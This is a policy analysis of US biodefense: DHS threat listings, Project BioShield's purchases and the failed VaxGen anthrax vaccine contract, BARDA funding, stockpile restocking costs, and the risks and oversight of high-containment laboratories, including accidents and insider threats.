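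Many officials made little use of the government's risk assessments. GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) found that DHS had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 risk and threat assessments since 2004, but that they directly informed only two of the department's 12 plans for responding to such attacks. Officials said the assessments had provided background for seven others but could not document this. Planners did not use them for the remaining three, and for two of those, they did not know the assessments existed.

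DHS agreed to write guidance on when its staff should use the assessments, but in April 2016 it put that work on hold indefinitely. It was instead developing a tool to estimate how much each of 102 programmes could reduce the risk of attack. Such estimates would be more useful than a ranking of agents, because officials choose between programmes. But the tool was still at an early stage, and its designers could repeat the old mistake of assuming that terrorists never respond to defences.

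### Twenty years on the list

A material threat determination has no expiry date. The U.S. Code requires DHS to assess threats "on an ongoing basis" and the two secretaries to send Congress all current determinations by 15 March each year. But it does not require DHS to reconsider an old determination by a set date or to justify keeping it. A 2014 bill would have required a review of whether the listed agents were still material threats, which could have made some products ineligible for BioShield money. Congress has amended the law several times since then without adding that requirement.

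DHS can reconsider an agent on request, but this depends on an official thinking to ask. In 2010, at the health department's request, it began an assessment of smallpox, which had been on the list for about six years. The fear that Iraq had smallpox had been one of the main reasons for alarm, yet DHS probably put the virus on the list after American inspectors had reported finding none there. That was not necessarily a mistake, since other countries or groups might have had the virus.

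Keeping a threat on the list costs nothing by itself, but the government spends money replacing the vaccines and drugs it has bought as they expire. GAO warned in 2007 that more than $100 million of anthrax vaccine in the stockpile could expire each year. A listing also has legal effects beyond BioShield. Since 2013, the health secretary has been able to authorise unapproved medicines against any listed agent without first declaring a separate emergency.

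The government scrutinizes the products more than the threats. Since 2019, the health secretary has had to review the stockpile every year and explain each new or replacement purchase, including its expected lifetime cost and whether the same resources could provide better protection if used differently. GAO must examine these reviews every five years. This scrutiny can expose a poor purchase, but the health secretary cannot remove an agent from the list because DHS makes that decision.

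The law assigns the main findings to the two secretaries, not to particular offices, so the administration's recent proposals to break up the DHS office that runs BioWatch, or to move it to the cybersecurity agency, would not change the list or the legal test. A reorganisation could still do damage if it scattered the people who prepare the assessments. DHS officials told GAO in 2011 that cooperation between agencies had relied on personal relationships, which are easily lost when staff move.

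The list also limits how well BioShield can serve the health department's current priorities, emerging respiratory diseases and antimicrobial resistance. The U.S. Code's *Procurement of security countermeasures for Strategic National Stockpile* barred officials from spending the original fund on countermeasures for naturally occurring disease. Today a product still generally has to work against a listed agent, unless regulators have authorised it for emergency use. Some products that work against a listed agent can also help against natural disease. In 2014, BARDA was supporting a new antibiotic for plague and tularemia, both on the list, that might also treat some cases of pneumonia and urinary tract infection.

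## What did Project BioShield buy, and why did its first large contract fail?

Project BioShield lets the health department order drugs and vaccines, including ones still in development, against agents that the Department of Homeland Security has listed as material threats. Its first order, in November 2004, was for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine from VaxGen, a small Californian company. VaxGen had delivered nothing when the government cancelled the $877.5 million contract two years later. Congress then allowed the government to pay for development as well as for finished products, and more than 20 BioShield products have since received approval. Many have no large commercial market, so the government has to keep buying replacements as they expire.

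### A guaranteed buyer

Under the original rules, a BioShield contract fixed the price and quantity of a product up to eight years before the company expected to deliver it. The government paid only when the company delivered a substantial part of the order, and it could cancel and owe nothing if the company failed to deliver. Congress set aside the whole ten-year fund in advance so that companies would not depend on a new vote every year, but it released the money in stages, with at most $890 million available in the first year and $3.4 billion by the end of FY2008.

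This reduced what the Congressional Research Service calls market risk, the danger that a company develops a product but finds no customer. The company still carried the development risk, the danger that the product fails. Kadlec (2013), in *Renewing the Project BioShield Act*, reports that even at the 50 largest drug companies, only about one candidate drug in six proves safe and effective in human trials. About two-thirds of failures come in the last phase of trials or after the company has applied for a licence, when it has already spent heavily.

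A large company can survive such odds because it has many products in development, but it also has more profitable things to work on than a vaccine with one customer. Small companies had fewer alternatives. Robert Kadlec, a BioShield supporter who later ran ASPR, says that before committing, companies wanted to know how much the government would buy, whether Congress would keep paying, who would be liable for side effects, and how regulators would judge a product whose effectiveness companies could test only in animals. According to the Federation of American Scientists, no large company bid for the anthrax vaccine contract because it was too risky.

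### The VaxGen contract

The United States already had an anthrax vaccine, BioThrax, which regulators had licensed in 1970. It required six doses over 18 months and then a booster every year. In the late 1980s, military researchers identified a promising alternative based on a single purified protein. In 2002, the government's infectious disease institute set out to turn this into a vaccine that needed no more than three doses, and gave development contracts to VaxGen and another company, Avecia.

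The health department placed its order before that work was finished. VaxGen was at least a year from completing its second phase of human trials and was still testing whether the vaccine stayed stable in storage, but the contract required 25 million doses within two years. Officials at the infectious disease institute told GAO that it was too early to buy. After the purchase contract began, the institute cancelled several stages of its own development contracts with VaxGen, which made it even harder for the company to deliver on time.

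One health department official put the chance of success at 80% to 90%, while a senior VaxGen official put it at 10% to 15%. The department had no objective way of measuring how mature the vaccine was. On the VaxGen official's estimate, the contract had an expected value of $88 million to $132 million, before the cost of making the vaccine. VaxGen eventually spent about $175 million of its own money, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Its managers told GAO that they had counted on the department to be flexible about deadlines. Department officials had felt an urgent need to show the public that a better vaccine was coming, according to GAO's full report.

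VaxGen had never licensed a vaccine, and its staff peaked at 120. It lost key people during the contract and lacked expertise in keeping vaccines stable. The infectious disease institute called in a panel of specialists. In conflicting accounts of what followed, institute officials said VaxGen turned down their offer to pay for outside experts, while VaxGen said the institute refused to fund the work the panel recommended. The health department could have advanced the company up to 10% of the contract's value, nearly $88 million, but rejected VaxGen's request.

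The requirements also changed. The contract was based on the assumption that doctors would give the vaccine in an emergency under the rules for experimental drugs. Those rules require written consent from every recipient and the same reporting as a clinical trial, which is impractical when vaccinating millions of people quickly. In June 2005, seven months into the contract, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on emergency use authorisations, the simpler route that the BioShield Act had created. Because this route eased the rules on consent and reporting, it could require more evidence about the product beforehand. The infectious disease institute had assumed that a BioShield product needed to be about 30% of the way to a full licence, but the guidance seemed to require 85% to 90%.

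VaxGen did not ask the FDA what data emergency use would require until December 2005. Around then, the FDA realized it did not know how the health department meant to use the vaccine and had to ask. The intended use mattered because regulators accept more uncertainty about a drug for a few dying patients than about a vaccine for millions of healthy people.

Meanwhile, the department was buying 10 million doses of BioThrax as a stopgap. The FDA can authorise an unlicensed product only if no adequate licensed alternative is available, so it told VaxGen that the new vaccine would be used only after BioThrax had run out. This made the new vaccine less urgent, and VaxGen believed it also raised the standard the vaccine had to meet.

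In May 2006, the department gave VaxGen two more years to begin deliveries. On 3 November, the FDA blocked the company's next trial with a clinical hold because VaxGen's data did not show that the vaccine was stable enough. VaxGen therefore missed its deadline to start the trial, and the department terminated the contract in December. The company kept about $2 million for security improvements the government had required, according to the Congressional Research Service. Kadlec gives the figure as $1.5 million.

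GAO identified three causes: the department had bought too early, VaxGen had accepted unrealistic terms, and nobody had settled at the start what evidence the vaccine would need or how the government would use it. Buying too early was probably the most important cause, because a company with a nearly finished vaccine could have coped better with extra tests and would have had less reason to accept deadlines it did not expect to meet.

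Because the government would pay only on delivery, taxpayers lost very little on the purchase contract, though they had also paid for some of the earlier development. But the government had spent two years relying on a vaccine that the supplier expected to fail. Other biotechnology companies began to question whether officials could define what they wanted.

### The old vaccine begins to expire

The government still had BioThrax, but its stocks were expiring. Three lots, about 520,000 doses in all, had expired by the end of January 2007. Another 28 lots, which had cost about $123 million, were due to expire in 2008, and 25 more, worth about $106 million, in 2009.

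The armed forces were using large quantities of the same vaccine, so GAO proposed that they take the oldest doses from the civilian stockpile while the manufacturer supplied fresh ones to replace them. Officials had discussed this in 2004 but saw obstacles in moving money between departments and in the departments' different arrangements for protecting the manufacturer against lawsuits. In March 2008, less than five months after GAO's report, they signed an agreement for a shared inventory, which suggests that the obstacles had not been very serious.

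GAO had less success with its other advice. The health department kept the expired doses in case of an emergency, although FDA rules prohibited their use. According to GAO, the department also took only some of the steps needed to ensure that future contracts stated from the start how the government would use a product and what evidence it required.

### Paying for development

*Turning biodefense dollars into products* (Trull, du Laney and Dibner, 2007) found in a survey that biodefense funding had produced only a handful of products for clinical development by early 2007. Congress had already passed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which became law on 19 December 2006, the date on VaxGen's termination letter.

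The act created BARDA to manage BioShield contracts and fund products that were not yet ready for one. BARDA was meant to help companies through the "valley of death", the late stages of development in which small firms often run out of money. According to *Advancing development of medical countermeasures*, an account of BARDA's work, the stages from phase 2 trials to launch typically cost $11.50 for every dollar spent on earlier research.

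The act also allowed BioShield to pay up to half of a contract's value before delivery, as a company reached agreed milestones. Under a contract the size of VaxGen's, that could be almost $439 million. The government would lose more if a product failed, but a company would be less likely to fail for lack of cash.

BARDA started slowly. The office already running BioShield had been widely criticised for its work, but the health department gave it BARDA's duties and planned to rename it. Congress authorised about $1 billion for BARDA but had provided only $201 million through 2008 (*Opportunity in the still-formative biodefense plan*, from the trade magazine Laser Focus World).

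By FY2013, Congress had moved $1.8 billion from the BioShield fund to BARDA, an amount equal to more than half of what the health department committed to purchases. VaxGen's experience suggests this was a sensible use of the money, since a guaranteed market is little help to a company that cannot afford to finish its product. But moving the money also reduced the guaranteed market, so companies could see it as a broken promise.

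### What the first ten years bought

The table shows what the government bought with the original fund, based on the Congressional Research Service's 2014 accounts. The restocking costs are estimates from ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026). The examples of use are mainly from ASPR's *Project BioShield Act at 20 Years* (2024).

| Threat and product | Company | $ million | Doses ordered | FDA approval for the intended use | Restocking, FY2025–29 ($ million) | Real use |
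|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax: new vaccine | VaxGen | 2 | 75 million, none delivered | Never | – | None |
| Anthrax: BioThrax vaccine | Emergent BioSolutions | 700 | 28.8 million | 1970, for use before exposure | 150, for its successor | Military vaccination |
| Anthrax: raxibacumab, an antibody | Human Genome Sciences, then GlaxoSmithKline | 530 | 125,000 | 2012 | None listed | Possibly skin anthrax |
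| Anthrax: immune globulin | Cangene | 224 | 20,000, half as raw material | 2015 | None listed | Possibly skin anthrax |
| Smallpox: Jynneos vaccine | Bavarian Nordic | 652 | 24 million | 2019 | 360 | Mpox |
| Smallpox: TPOXX, an antiviral | SIGA | 433 | 1.7 million | 2018 | 277, capsules only | Mpox |
| Botulism: antitoxin | Cangene | 476 | 200,000 | 2013 | 277 | Natural botulism |
| Radiation: four treatments | Fleming, Akorn, Amgen, Sanofi | 234 | 5.9 million | Two approved when bought | 605, for one of them | Two also help cancer patients |
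| Nerve agents: midazolam | Pfizer | 58 | 1.5 million injectors and vials | Not when bought | None listed | None reported |

ASPR reports that anthrax antitoxins have treated skin anthrax but does not name the products. None of the products purchased has been used in response to the kind of large attack that justified buying it.

BioThrax cost about $24 a dose, raxibacumab about $4,200, and anthrax immune globulin, which comes from the blood of vaccinated people, about $11,200. The two expensive products are for people who are already ill, so the government needs far fewer doses of them, but 145,000 treatments would still be too few if an attack made hundreds of thousands of people sick.

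The government made its largest smallpox vaccine purchase outside BioShield. In November 2001, it ordered 155 million doses from the British company Acambis for $428 million, or about $2.76 a dose. Acambis delivered the vaccine, and the FDA licensed it as ACAM2000 in 2007. Acambis had an easier task than VaxGen because its product was a modern version of a vaccine that doctors had used for decades. Acambis also already had a government contract for smallpox vaccine, and a much larger company, Baxter, helped with manufacturing. Ordering in advance therefore worked with Acambis, which mainly had to produce a familiar vaccine in a new way, but failed with VaxGen, which still had to find out whether its vaccine would remain stable in storage.

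BioShield bought a smallpox vaccine, Jynneos, for people who cannot safely take the ordinary kind. It cost about $27 a dose, and each person needs two doses. Ravi and Adalja note that federal agencies bought another 4 million doses in 2014, which brought the total to enough for 14 million people. The government's stated requirement was enough for 66 million, according to *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*. After ten years, one of BioShield's more successful purchases covered about a fifth of the people it was meant for.

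### From a ten-year fund to yearly budgets

The advance appropriation ran out in FY2013. Congress has since funded BioShield year by year, starting with $255 million for FY2014. In 2019 it authorised $7.1 billion over ten years, but an authorisation only permits later spending, and ASPR says Congress has not provided this sum. Annual funding has still grown, reaching $850 million for FY2026, less than the $1 billion companies had sought in the Alliance for Biosecurity's *FY 2026 Appropriations Requests* (2025).

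The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Budgeting for Medical Countermeasures* (2019) warned that yearly funding raised doubts about whether the programme could last. Companies also say that a long-term fund makes it easier to attract investors. The Congressional Research Service was less worried, because the Defense Department and NASA manage complicated purchases with annual budgets, and Congress can let BioShield keep unspent money for later years. It also noted that a large fund set aside for many years is a tempting source of money for other purposes. Congress did withdraw or redirect about 40% of the first fund.

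By 2017, BioShield had helped the government buy 27 products, six of them FDA-approved, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center. In 2024, ASPR counted 39 products that BioShield had supported with more than $12 billion over 20 years. Three were already approved when the government bought them. Of the rest, 22 had since won approval, two were available under different rules and six were in late-stage development. ASPR does not say what happened to the remaining six. An ASPR web page lists 29 projects and 25 approved products, so any success rate for the programme is approximate.

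Approvals rose after the 2006 reforms. BARDA probably deserves some credit, because it paid for the stages at which VaxGen had run into trouble. But a new medicine can take a decade or more to develop, so some products that companies began developing in the early 2000s would have reached approval in the 2010s anyway.

Each successful product adds a continuing expense. Once the FDA approves a product, the job of buying it may pass from BioShield to the Strategic National Stockpile, which has a separate budget. Two products moved in FY2025, and up to 11 more may follow by FY2029. ASPR's table lists the cost of restocking all 13 as $126 million in FY2025 and $947 million in FY2029, about $2.8 billion over five years. The text of the same document has $854 million, without explaining the difference. If the table is right, replacing these products in FY2029 would cost almost as much as the stockpile's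 entire FY2026 funding, and the stockpile also has to buy antibiotics, chemical antidotes and many other supplies.

ASPR warns that without more money, some products could disappear because their manufacturers have no other large customer. The government would then lose what it had spent on developing them.

The government can reduce the expense in several ways. The FDA can test ageing drugs and extend their expiry dates, but this programme excludes vaccines and antitoxins, which are among the most expensive items. A freeze-dried version of Jynneos is more stable than the original. The government can also pay a manufacturer to hold a reserve and rotate it through ordinary sales, as it arranged for two of the radiation treatments, but this works only for medicines that hospitals also use.

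### Reliance on Emergent

Four of the first eight BioShield solicitations were for a specific product from a specific company, without open competition. All the contracts that suppliers had completed by June 2007 were of this kind, and the products needed no further development. The Congressional Research Service could not see why the health department had bought them through BioShield instead of through the ordinary process for the stockpile.

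The most contentious supplier was Emergent BioSolutions, which made BioThrax, the only licensed anthrax vaccine. The government paid Emergent about twice as much per dose as it had promised VaxGen, although Emergent had no development risk. If each recipient needed the full licensed course of six doses, BioThrax would cost about $146 per person, compared with $35 for three doses of VaxGen's vaccine. Critics argued that BioThrax was inferior and had too many side effects, and that Emergent was winning orders because it had no competitors.

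Emergent replied that the FDA and the Institute of Medicine had found the vaccine safe, and that it was meeting an urgent need with the only approved product. This was a good answer to the claim that the government should not have bought BioThrax at all, especially once VaxGen had failed, but it did not address the price. The Institute of Medicine had also called the vaccine "far from optimal" and supported developing a new one.

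Buying from the existing supplier also made it harder for a rival to emerge. The stopgap order, for example, lowered the priority of VaxGen's vaccine. Emergent later expanded by buying Cangene in 2014 and then raxibacumab and ACAM2000 in 2017. The products it had made or acquired by then accounted for $1.9 billion, or 58%, of BioShield's purchases from the original fund, though much of that money had gone to their previous owners. Emergent now also supplies Tembexa, a second smallpox antiviral, and has announced a $17 million addition to its federal contract for the drug (Emergent BioSolutions, 2025).

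Because one company makes so many of the products, a financial or manufacturing problem there could affect several parts of the stockpile at once. A second manufacturer would reduce that risk, but the government would have to pay it to stay ready for orders that might never come. ASPR hopes that other countries will buy more of these products, which would help keep factories open and might support additional capacity. For smallpox, at least, the government has alternatives, including vaccine from Bavarian Nordic and antivirals from SIGA.

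### Too much money or too little?

Some critics think the government spent too much on unlikely threats. Klotz (2008), in *Casting a Wider Net for Countermeasure R&D Funding Decisions*, objected to risk assessments that ranked biological attacks above natural infectious diseases and a possible influenza pandemic, and wanted a wider public debate about how to divide the money. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2014 that Congress might reasonably stop funding BioShield, since it was hard to tell how much safer the programme had made the country and no attack had occurred since 2001.

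Others thought the government was spending too little to get the countermeasures it wanted. In *Incentives for biodefense countermeasure development*, Matheny and several colleagues (2007) argued that existing incentives had not attracted enough investment from industry, and recommended expanding BioShield. In *Cost/success projections for US biodefense countermeasure development*, Matheny, Mair and Smith (2008) compared the medicines in clinical development with the government's requirements. They argued that the budget largely determines the chance of success, so officials should decide how much risk of failure they will accept and fund development accordingly.

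Kadlec's one-in-six success rate shows why. If failures are independent, the chance of getting at least one working product depends on the number of candidates:

| Candidates in trials | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 4 | 52% |
| 13 | 91% |

The health department ordered its new anthrax vaccine from one company, while the infectious disease institute was supporting two. Even two would probably not have been enough, particularly since both were developing the same type of vaccine and might have failed for the same reason. The government would have needed about 150 candidates to have a 90% chance of a product against each of the 12 biological agents on the 2006 list, and even then the chance of succeeding against all 12 would have been about 30%. *Tools for Planning and Coordinating Development of Medical Countermeasures* notes that many biodefense specialists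 came to regard this "one drug for each bug" approach as unachievable.

The two criticisms are compatible. BioShield had too little money to produce a countermeasure for every listed threat, but that is a reason to spend more only if the countermeasures would be worth their full cost, including decades of restocking. It is much easier to show that a product is worth its cost if doctors would use it anyway.

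BARDA has moved some way in that direction. In a solicitation for a new antibiotic, BARDA (2025) offered BioShield money for late-stage development and a possible purchase. The drug has to work against at least two of the drug-resistant infections that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ranks as urgent or serious threats, so hospitals could use it even without a plague or anthrax attack.

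## Why did high-containment laboratories multiply, and what risks did they add?

Biodefense money paid for high-containment laboratories as well as drugs and vaccines, and by 2008 the United States had more than 1,600 registered BSL-3 laboratories. No agency had worked out how many the country needed or assessed their combined risk. More laboratories meant more places where an accident could happen and more people who could misuse their access. Regulated laboratories have caused no reported illness among the general public since 2003, but the available data are too poor to estimate how likely a serious escape is.

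### How much the number grew

The best-known figures are for BSL-4 laboratories and come from testimony to Congress by GAO's chief technologist. Rhodes (2007), in *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories*, counted 5 before the 2001 attacks and 15 six years later, but the 15 included laboratories still under construction and at least one that was only planned. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) reported seven in operation by June 2009 and 13 expected eventually. Among the original five, Rhodes included a small laboratory at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Bethesda, while the 2009 report instead listed one in Galveston, Texas.

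BSL-3 laboratories multiplied much faster. The table adds those registered with the CDC to those registered with the Department of Agriculture. The 2024 figures come from the Federal Select Agent Program, which the two agencies run jointly.

| Registered for select agents | 2004 | 2008 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions with BSL-3 laboratories | 191 | 279 | 181 |
| BSL-3 laboratories | 705 | 1,643 | – |
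| Institutions with BSL-4 laboratories | 5 | 5 | 8 |

Nearly all the growth was in laboratories registered with the CDC, where the number of BSL-3 laboratories rose from 415 to 1,362. Universities accounted for the largest share, with their laboratories increasing from 120 to 474.

These numbers probably exaggerate how much was built. An institution could count a single room or a whole suite as one laboratory. Full registration became compulsory only in November 2003, so some of the early increase may have come from existing laboratories completing their registration. While the CDC's count of laboratories more than tripled, the number of institutions running them rose by 61%, and the number of people with CDC approval to enter rose by only 24%, to 10,365. The number of people is probably a better guide to risk than the number of laboratories, since most accidents begin with human error.

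The register has been shrinking for about a decade. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 institutions withdrew. About a third fewer registered institutions had BSL-3 laboratories in 2024 than in 2008.

All these figures are minimums, because laboratories have to register only if they hold select agents, which excludes those that work only with pathogens such as West Nile virus or tuberculosis. Some owners also build laboratories to BSL-3 standards in case they need that level of containment later, and do less dangerous work there in the meantime. CDC officials acknowledged to GAO that they did not know how many unregistered BSL-3 laboratories existed.

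### Why nobody chose the total

After the anthrax letters, the government's infectious disease institute concluded that a shortage of secure laboratory space was holding back work on medical countermeasures. It then funded 13 regional BSL-3 laboratories and two national ones with BSL-4 space. States also spent their preparedness grants on laboratories. They had 69 public health laboratories at BSL-3 in 2001 and 139 in 2003, and by 2009 every state had at least one. Other federal departments built their own. At Fort Detrick alone, the infectious disease institute, the Department of Homeland Security and the army were each planning or building a new BSL-4 laboratory in 2009.

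The agencies that made these decisions had separate missions and budgets, and no one compared their plans with what the country as a whole needed, though each decision may have made sense for the agency that made it. None of the 12 federal agencies GAO surveyed was responsible for tracking the total number of high-containment laboratories, and none knew what it was. GAO thought this understandable in the emergency of 2001, but more than seven years later it still could not find a government-wide estimate of need.

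GAO asked the National Security Advisor to put one body in charge of assessing the need for high-containment laboratories and their combined risk. White House security staff replied that this was "not in the best interests of U.S. national security" and would not explain how they had decided, according to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013). GAO then turned to the White House science office, which agreed to review research needs periodically but thought a single body for all the laboratories would be cumbersome. Agencies have been much more willing to fix specific problems than to take responsibility for the combined risk. They have acted on 49 of the 58 recommendations that GAO made over a decade to improve the safety and security of pathogen research, but as of December 2025 nobody had carried out the recommendation to put one body in charge, according to GAO's *High Risk Research*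 (2026).

This evidence does not prove that the United States built too many laboratories overall, since it may have had too many of one kind and too few of another. A 2012 National Academy of Sciences report found a critical need for a modern BSL-4 laboratory that could hold large animals. The government expected that laboratory to cost $1.14 billion.

Oversight did not keep pace with construction. In 2004, the CDC's select agent office had $14.2 million and 25 inspectors, or one inspector for every 17 BSL-3 laboratories on its register. In 2008, it had $12.1 million and 28 inspectors, or one for every 49. In Britain, a new high-containment laboratory had to notify the national safety regulator before starting work, and many needed its consent or a licence. The British regulator therefore knew how many of these laboratories the country had, while no American agency knew the US total.

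### Accidents

The best-documented American case began at Texas A&M University in February 2006. A researcher who normally worked with tuberculosis helped with an experiment on *Brucella*, a select agent that causes a flu-like and sometimes severe disease. She was not authorised to work with it and had no training in its dangers. The bacteria infected her while she was cleaning the equipment, probably through her eyes, because her protective glasses did not fit tightly. Federal inspectors visited 13 days later and noticed nothing. She fell ill about six weeks after the exposure. A doctor diagnosed flu, and the correct diagnosis came only in mid-April.

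The university broke the law by not reporting the infection. A watchdog group discovered it a year later in documents obtained under Texas's freedom of information law. Inspectors then found that several other workers had antibodies suggesting exposure to a different select agent. According to Rhodes, the university had also failed to report missing vials and animals. GAO investigators had asked about exposures in November 2006, at a meeting with all the key officials who knew, but the officials told them nothing. In June 2007, the CDC suspended all the university's work with select agents, and the university later paid a $1 million fine. Brucellosis rarely passes between people, so the nine-week delay in diagnosis endangered the researcher more than the public, but the same delay with a contagious disease could have been disastrous.

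That same June, lightning struck near the CDC's new BSL-4 building in Atlanta and cut off both its main and backup power for about an hour. The outage stopped the fans that keep air flowing inwards, an important barrier against leaks. Builders on a neighbouring site had earlier cut a buried grounding cable, and no one at the CDC had noticed. The laboratory had not yet opened, so nothing escaped. Ordinary building codes did not require anyone to monitor the cable, and the United States had no national construction standards for such laboratories.

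In June 2014, a CDC scientist prepared anthrax samples with a chemical method that nobody had properly tested on spores. After test plates showed no growth, colleagues took the samples to laboratories with weaker protection. Some bacteria had survived, potentially exposing dozens of workers, though none fell ill. In *High-Containment Laboratories*, Kingsbury (2014) explains that staff would normally have destroyed the plates straight away. A fault in the sterilising equipment delayed this, and a week later a scientist noticed bacteria growing on one. Without that fault, the CDC might never have learned of the exposure.

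In July, the CDC disclosed a second lapse, a shipment of bird flu virus that may have exposed laboratory workers. It then stopped sending out high-hazard materials until advisers had reviewed its procedures (Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*). That month, forgotten vials of smallpox virus, possibly still live, also turned up at NIH in Bethesda, which was not one of the two places known to hold the virus.

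In May 2015, the Defense Department found that it had been making a mistake much like the CDC's, on a larger scale. According to GAO, it had sent live anthrax to laboratories in the United States and abroad because its procedures for killing the bacteria were inadequate. Better buildings would not have prevented either accident, because people thought the bacteria were dead when they carried or mailed them out.

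The regulators also had a conflict of interest. The CDC helps run the select agent programme and operates some of the laboratories that the programme inspects. In 2016, GAO found that the programme had referred incidents of this kind at various laboratories for possible penalties, but had not referred two that occurred in 2014 within the CDC's parent department. The Scientist reported that a later GAO investigation again criticised the programme's lack of independence.

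### Insiders

If the Justice Department is right that Bruce Ivins mailed the anthrax letters, his case shows how hard it is to screen staff. Ivins had worked at Fort Detrick for 28 years. He advised the FBI in the early months of the investigation, and in 2003 he received the Defense Department's highest award for civilian employees. He kept his security clearance and passed a lie detector test that included questions about the letters. According to GAO, he was still certified under the army's staff reliability programme when the laboratory barred him from its high-containment rooms in November 2007.

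Since 2003, everyone who wants access to select agents has needed to pass an FBI check of criminal, immigration and other records. In 2024, the check excluded 18 people, seven of them because they were in the country unlawfully. It would probably not have caught a respected scientist without a disqualifying record. Inventory checks cannot solve the problem either, because a thief needs only a trace of bacteria to grow more. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2009 that "a determined adversary cannot be prevented from obtaining very dangerous biological materials".

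GAO points out that Ivins would be the only known attacker among several thousand American scientists and technicians over some 60 years. As a rough calculation, if 5,000 people had access for ten years each and one of them carried out an attack, the rate would be one attack per 50,000 person-years. At that rate, 10,000 people working for the following 20 years would have produced about four more attacks, but none are known. Combining the two periods gives one attack per 250,000 person-years, or about one every 28 years among the 8,902 people who had access in 2024.

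Because the estimate rests on a single attack, the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. The approved staff also include maintenance, security and computer workers, few of whom would know how to make a weapon. The argument for limiting the number of approved staff depends on who carried out the attack. If Ivins was guilty, training and admitting more people adds to the danger that biodefense is supposed to reduce. The argument is weaker if the attacker was an outsider, because there would then be no known case of an American biodefense worker carrying out such an attack.

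### Estimating the combined risk of accidents

The expected number of escapes each year is

number of institutions × incidents per institution × chance that an incident leads to spread outside

In 2024, 230 registered institutions filed 273 reports of releases, an average of about 1.2 each. "Release" here includes any exposure of a worker and any leak beyond the first physical barrier, even if it stays inside the room. So the first two terms are known, at least for registered laboratories, and the table shows how much the result depends on the third.

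| Chance that an incident leads to spread outside | Expected escapes | Chance of none in 22 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | one every 4 years | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | one every 37 years | 55% |
| 1 in 100,000 | one every 370 years | 94% |
| 1 in 1 million | one every 3,700 years | 99% |

The programme knows of no spread to the public from 2003 to 2024. This makes a chance of 1 in 1,000 very unlikely, even with fewer reports in earlier years. But it is consistent with a chance of 1 in 10,000, and an escape every few decades would matter a great deal if the organism could start a pandemic.

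Even the number of incidents is hard to interpret. Judicial Watch quotes an official count of 193 releases in 2018, so reports rose by about 40% in six years, although the number of registered institutions was generally declining. Laboratories may have had more accidents, or they may have become more willing to report small ones. CDC figures for an earlier year list 46 possible releases, of which officials confirmed five, all because laboratory workers had fallen ill. Counting only confirmed releases would thus give a rate about nine times lower than counting every report. Experts told GAO that many incidents probably go unreported because they have no serious consequences. Laboratories may also avoid reporting incidents for fear of bad publicity or losing grants.

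The chance of spread varies even more, because it depends on the organism. Influenza passes between people far more easily than brucellosis or anthrax. A few laboratories that work with contagious viruses may therefore account for most of the danger, and an average across all laboratories hides this. A better estimate would need the number of incidents for each organism alongside the amount of work done with it, and nobody has published those figures together. If each of the three terms is uncertain by a factor of ten, the highest estimate will be a thousand times the lowest, even without considering how many people an outbreak might kill.

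The White House science office denied in 2013 that more laboratories had meant more risk. GAO replied that every laboratory carries some risk, so each new one adds to the total. This is true if nothing else changes, but three times as many laboratories, each with a quarter of the old risk, would carry 25% less risk in total. The rules did become much stricter after 2001, but neither GAO nor the science office had measurements to show whether total risk had fallen. GAO had also changed its view of new laboratories. Rhodes told Congress in 2007 that they would be riskier because their staff had less experience, but two years later GAO wrote that nobody knew how they compared with established ones.

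### The case for the laboratories

The strongest evidence in the laboratories' favour is their safety record. The Federal Select Agent Program reports no deaths among laboratory workers since 2003 and no illnesses or deaths among the public from work with select agents in the places it regulates. None of the 273 releases in 2024 made anyone ill. But this record comes from the regulator, relies on laboratories to report their own accidents, and leaves out unregistered laboratories. It also starts two years after the anthrax letters, so it excludes them.

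Still, a community outbreak of a rare disease near a laboratory would be difficult to hide, so the absence of any known case is meaningful evidence that none has occurred. GAO itself accepts that modern air filtration and design have made each laboratory safer. But established laboratories can fail too. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from Britain's Pirbright site through a leaking pipe.

The laboratories also meet needs other than research. Many are state or local public health laboratories that test samples from patients. In 2024, clinical, public health and other laboratories reported 1,484 identifications of select agents to the programme, including 214 of the bacterium that causes tularemia. Closing such a laboratory would reduce the risk of an accident but could delay the diagnosis of a natural outbreak or an attack.

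### What the select agent rules cost research

Before 2002, federal rules mainly covered transfers of select agents between laboratories. A law passed that year extended the rules to anyone who possessed or used these agents. Institutions must now register, have federal approval for every person with access, and keep written plans for security, safety and emergencies. They must also report any theft, loss or release immediately. Each violation carries a fine of up to $500,000 for an institution. By April 2009, the CDC's parent department had fined 13 institutions a total of about $2 million, half of it from Texas A&M.

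The rules take up a good deal of scientists' time. In 2024, regulators approved 960 changes to registrations, including 551 changes to work they had already approved. One institution that applied to register in 2019 was not approved until 2024, and another that applied in 2019 gave up. The three institutions that left the programme in 2024 said they no longer needed select agents, which does not show whether the rules had made the work less attractive.

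Tighter checks on staff would add to the burden on research. Based on interviews with scientists, GAO judged the effect of stricter controls on scientific output to be "unquantifiable but nevertheless very real". The government's biosecurity advisory board found too little evidence that staff reliability programmes worked to justify the burden of a national one. That was a reasonable conclusion, given how Ivins fared under the army's programme. GAO wanted the government to test which controls reduce risk and concentrate on those, which would be better than adding more checks after each scandal.

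The list of select agents also determines which incidents regulators hear about. In January 2024, the health department proposed removing three *Brucella* species, the organisms that laboratories most often register with the CDC (Federal Register (2024)). This would free many laboratories from paperwork for a disease that rarely spreads between people, but they would no longer have to report an infection like the one at Texas A&M to the programme.

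### New limits on risky research

Since 2025, the federal government has focused more on what laboratories do than on how many there are. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the White House science office to write stricter rules for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which includes experiments that could make an organism more harmful to people, for example by helping it spread. The order also called for federal funding of such work to stop until the rules were ready, and NIH suspended its funding in June. A Biden administration policy on similar research had been due to take effect in May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024).

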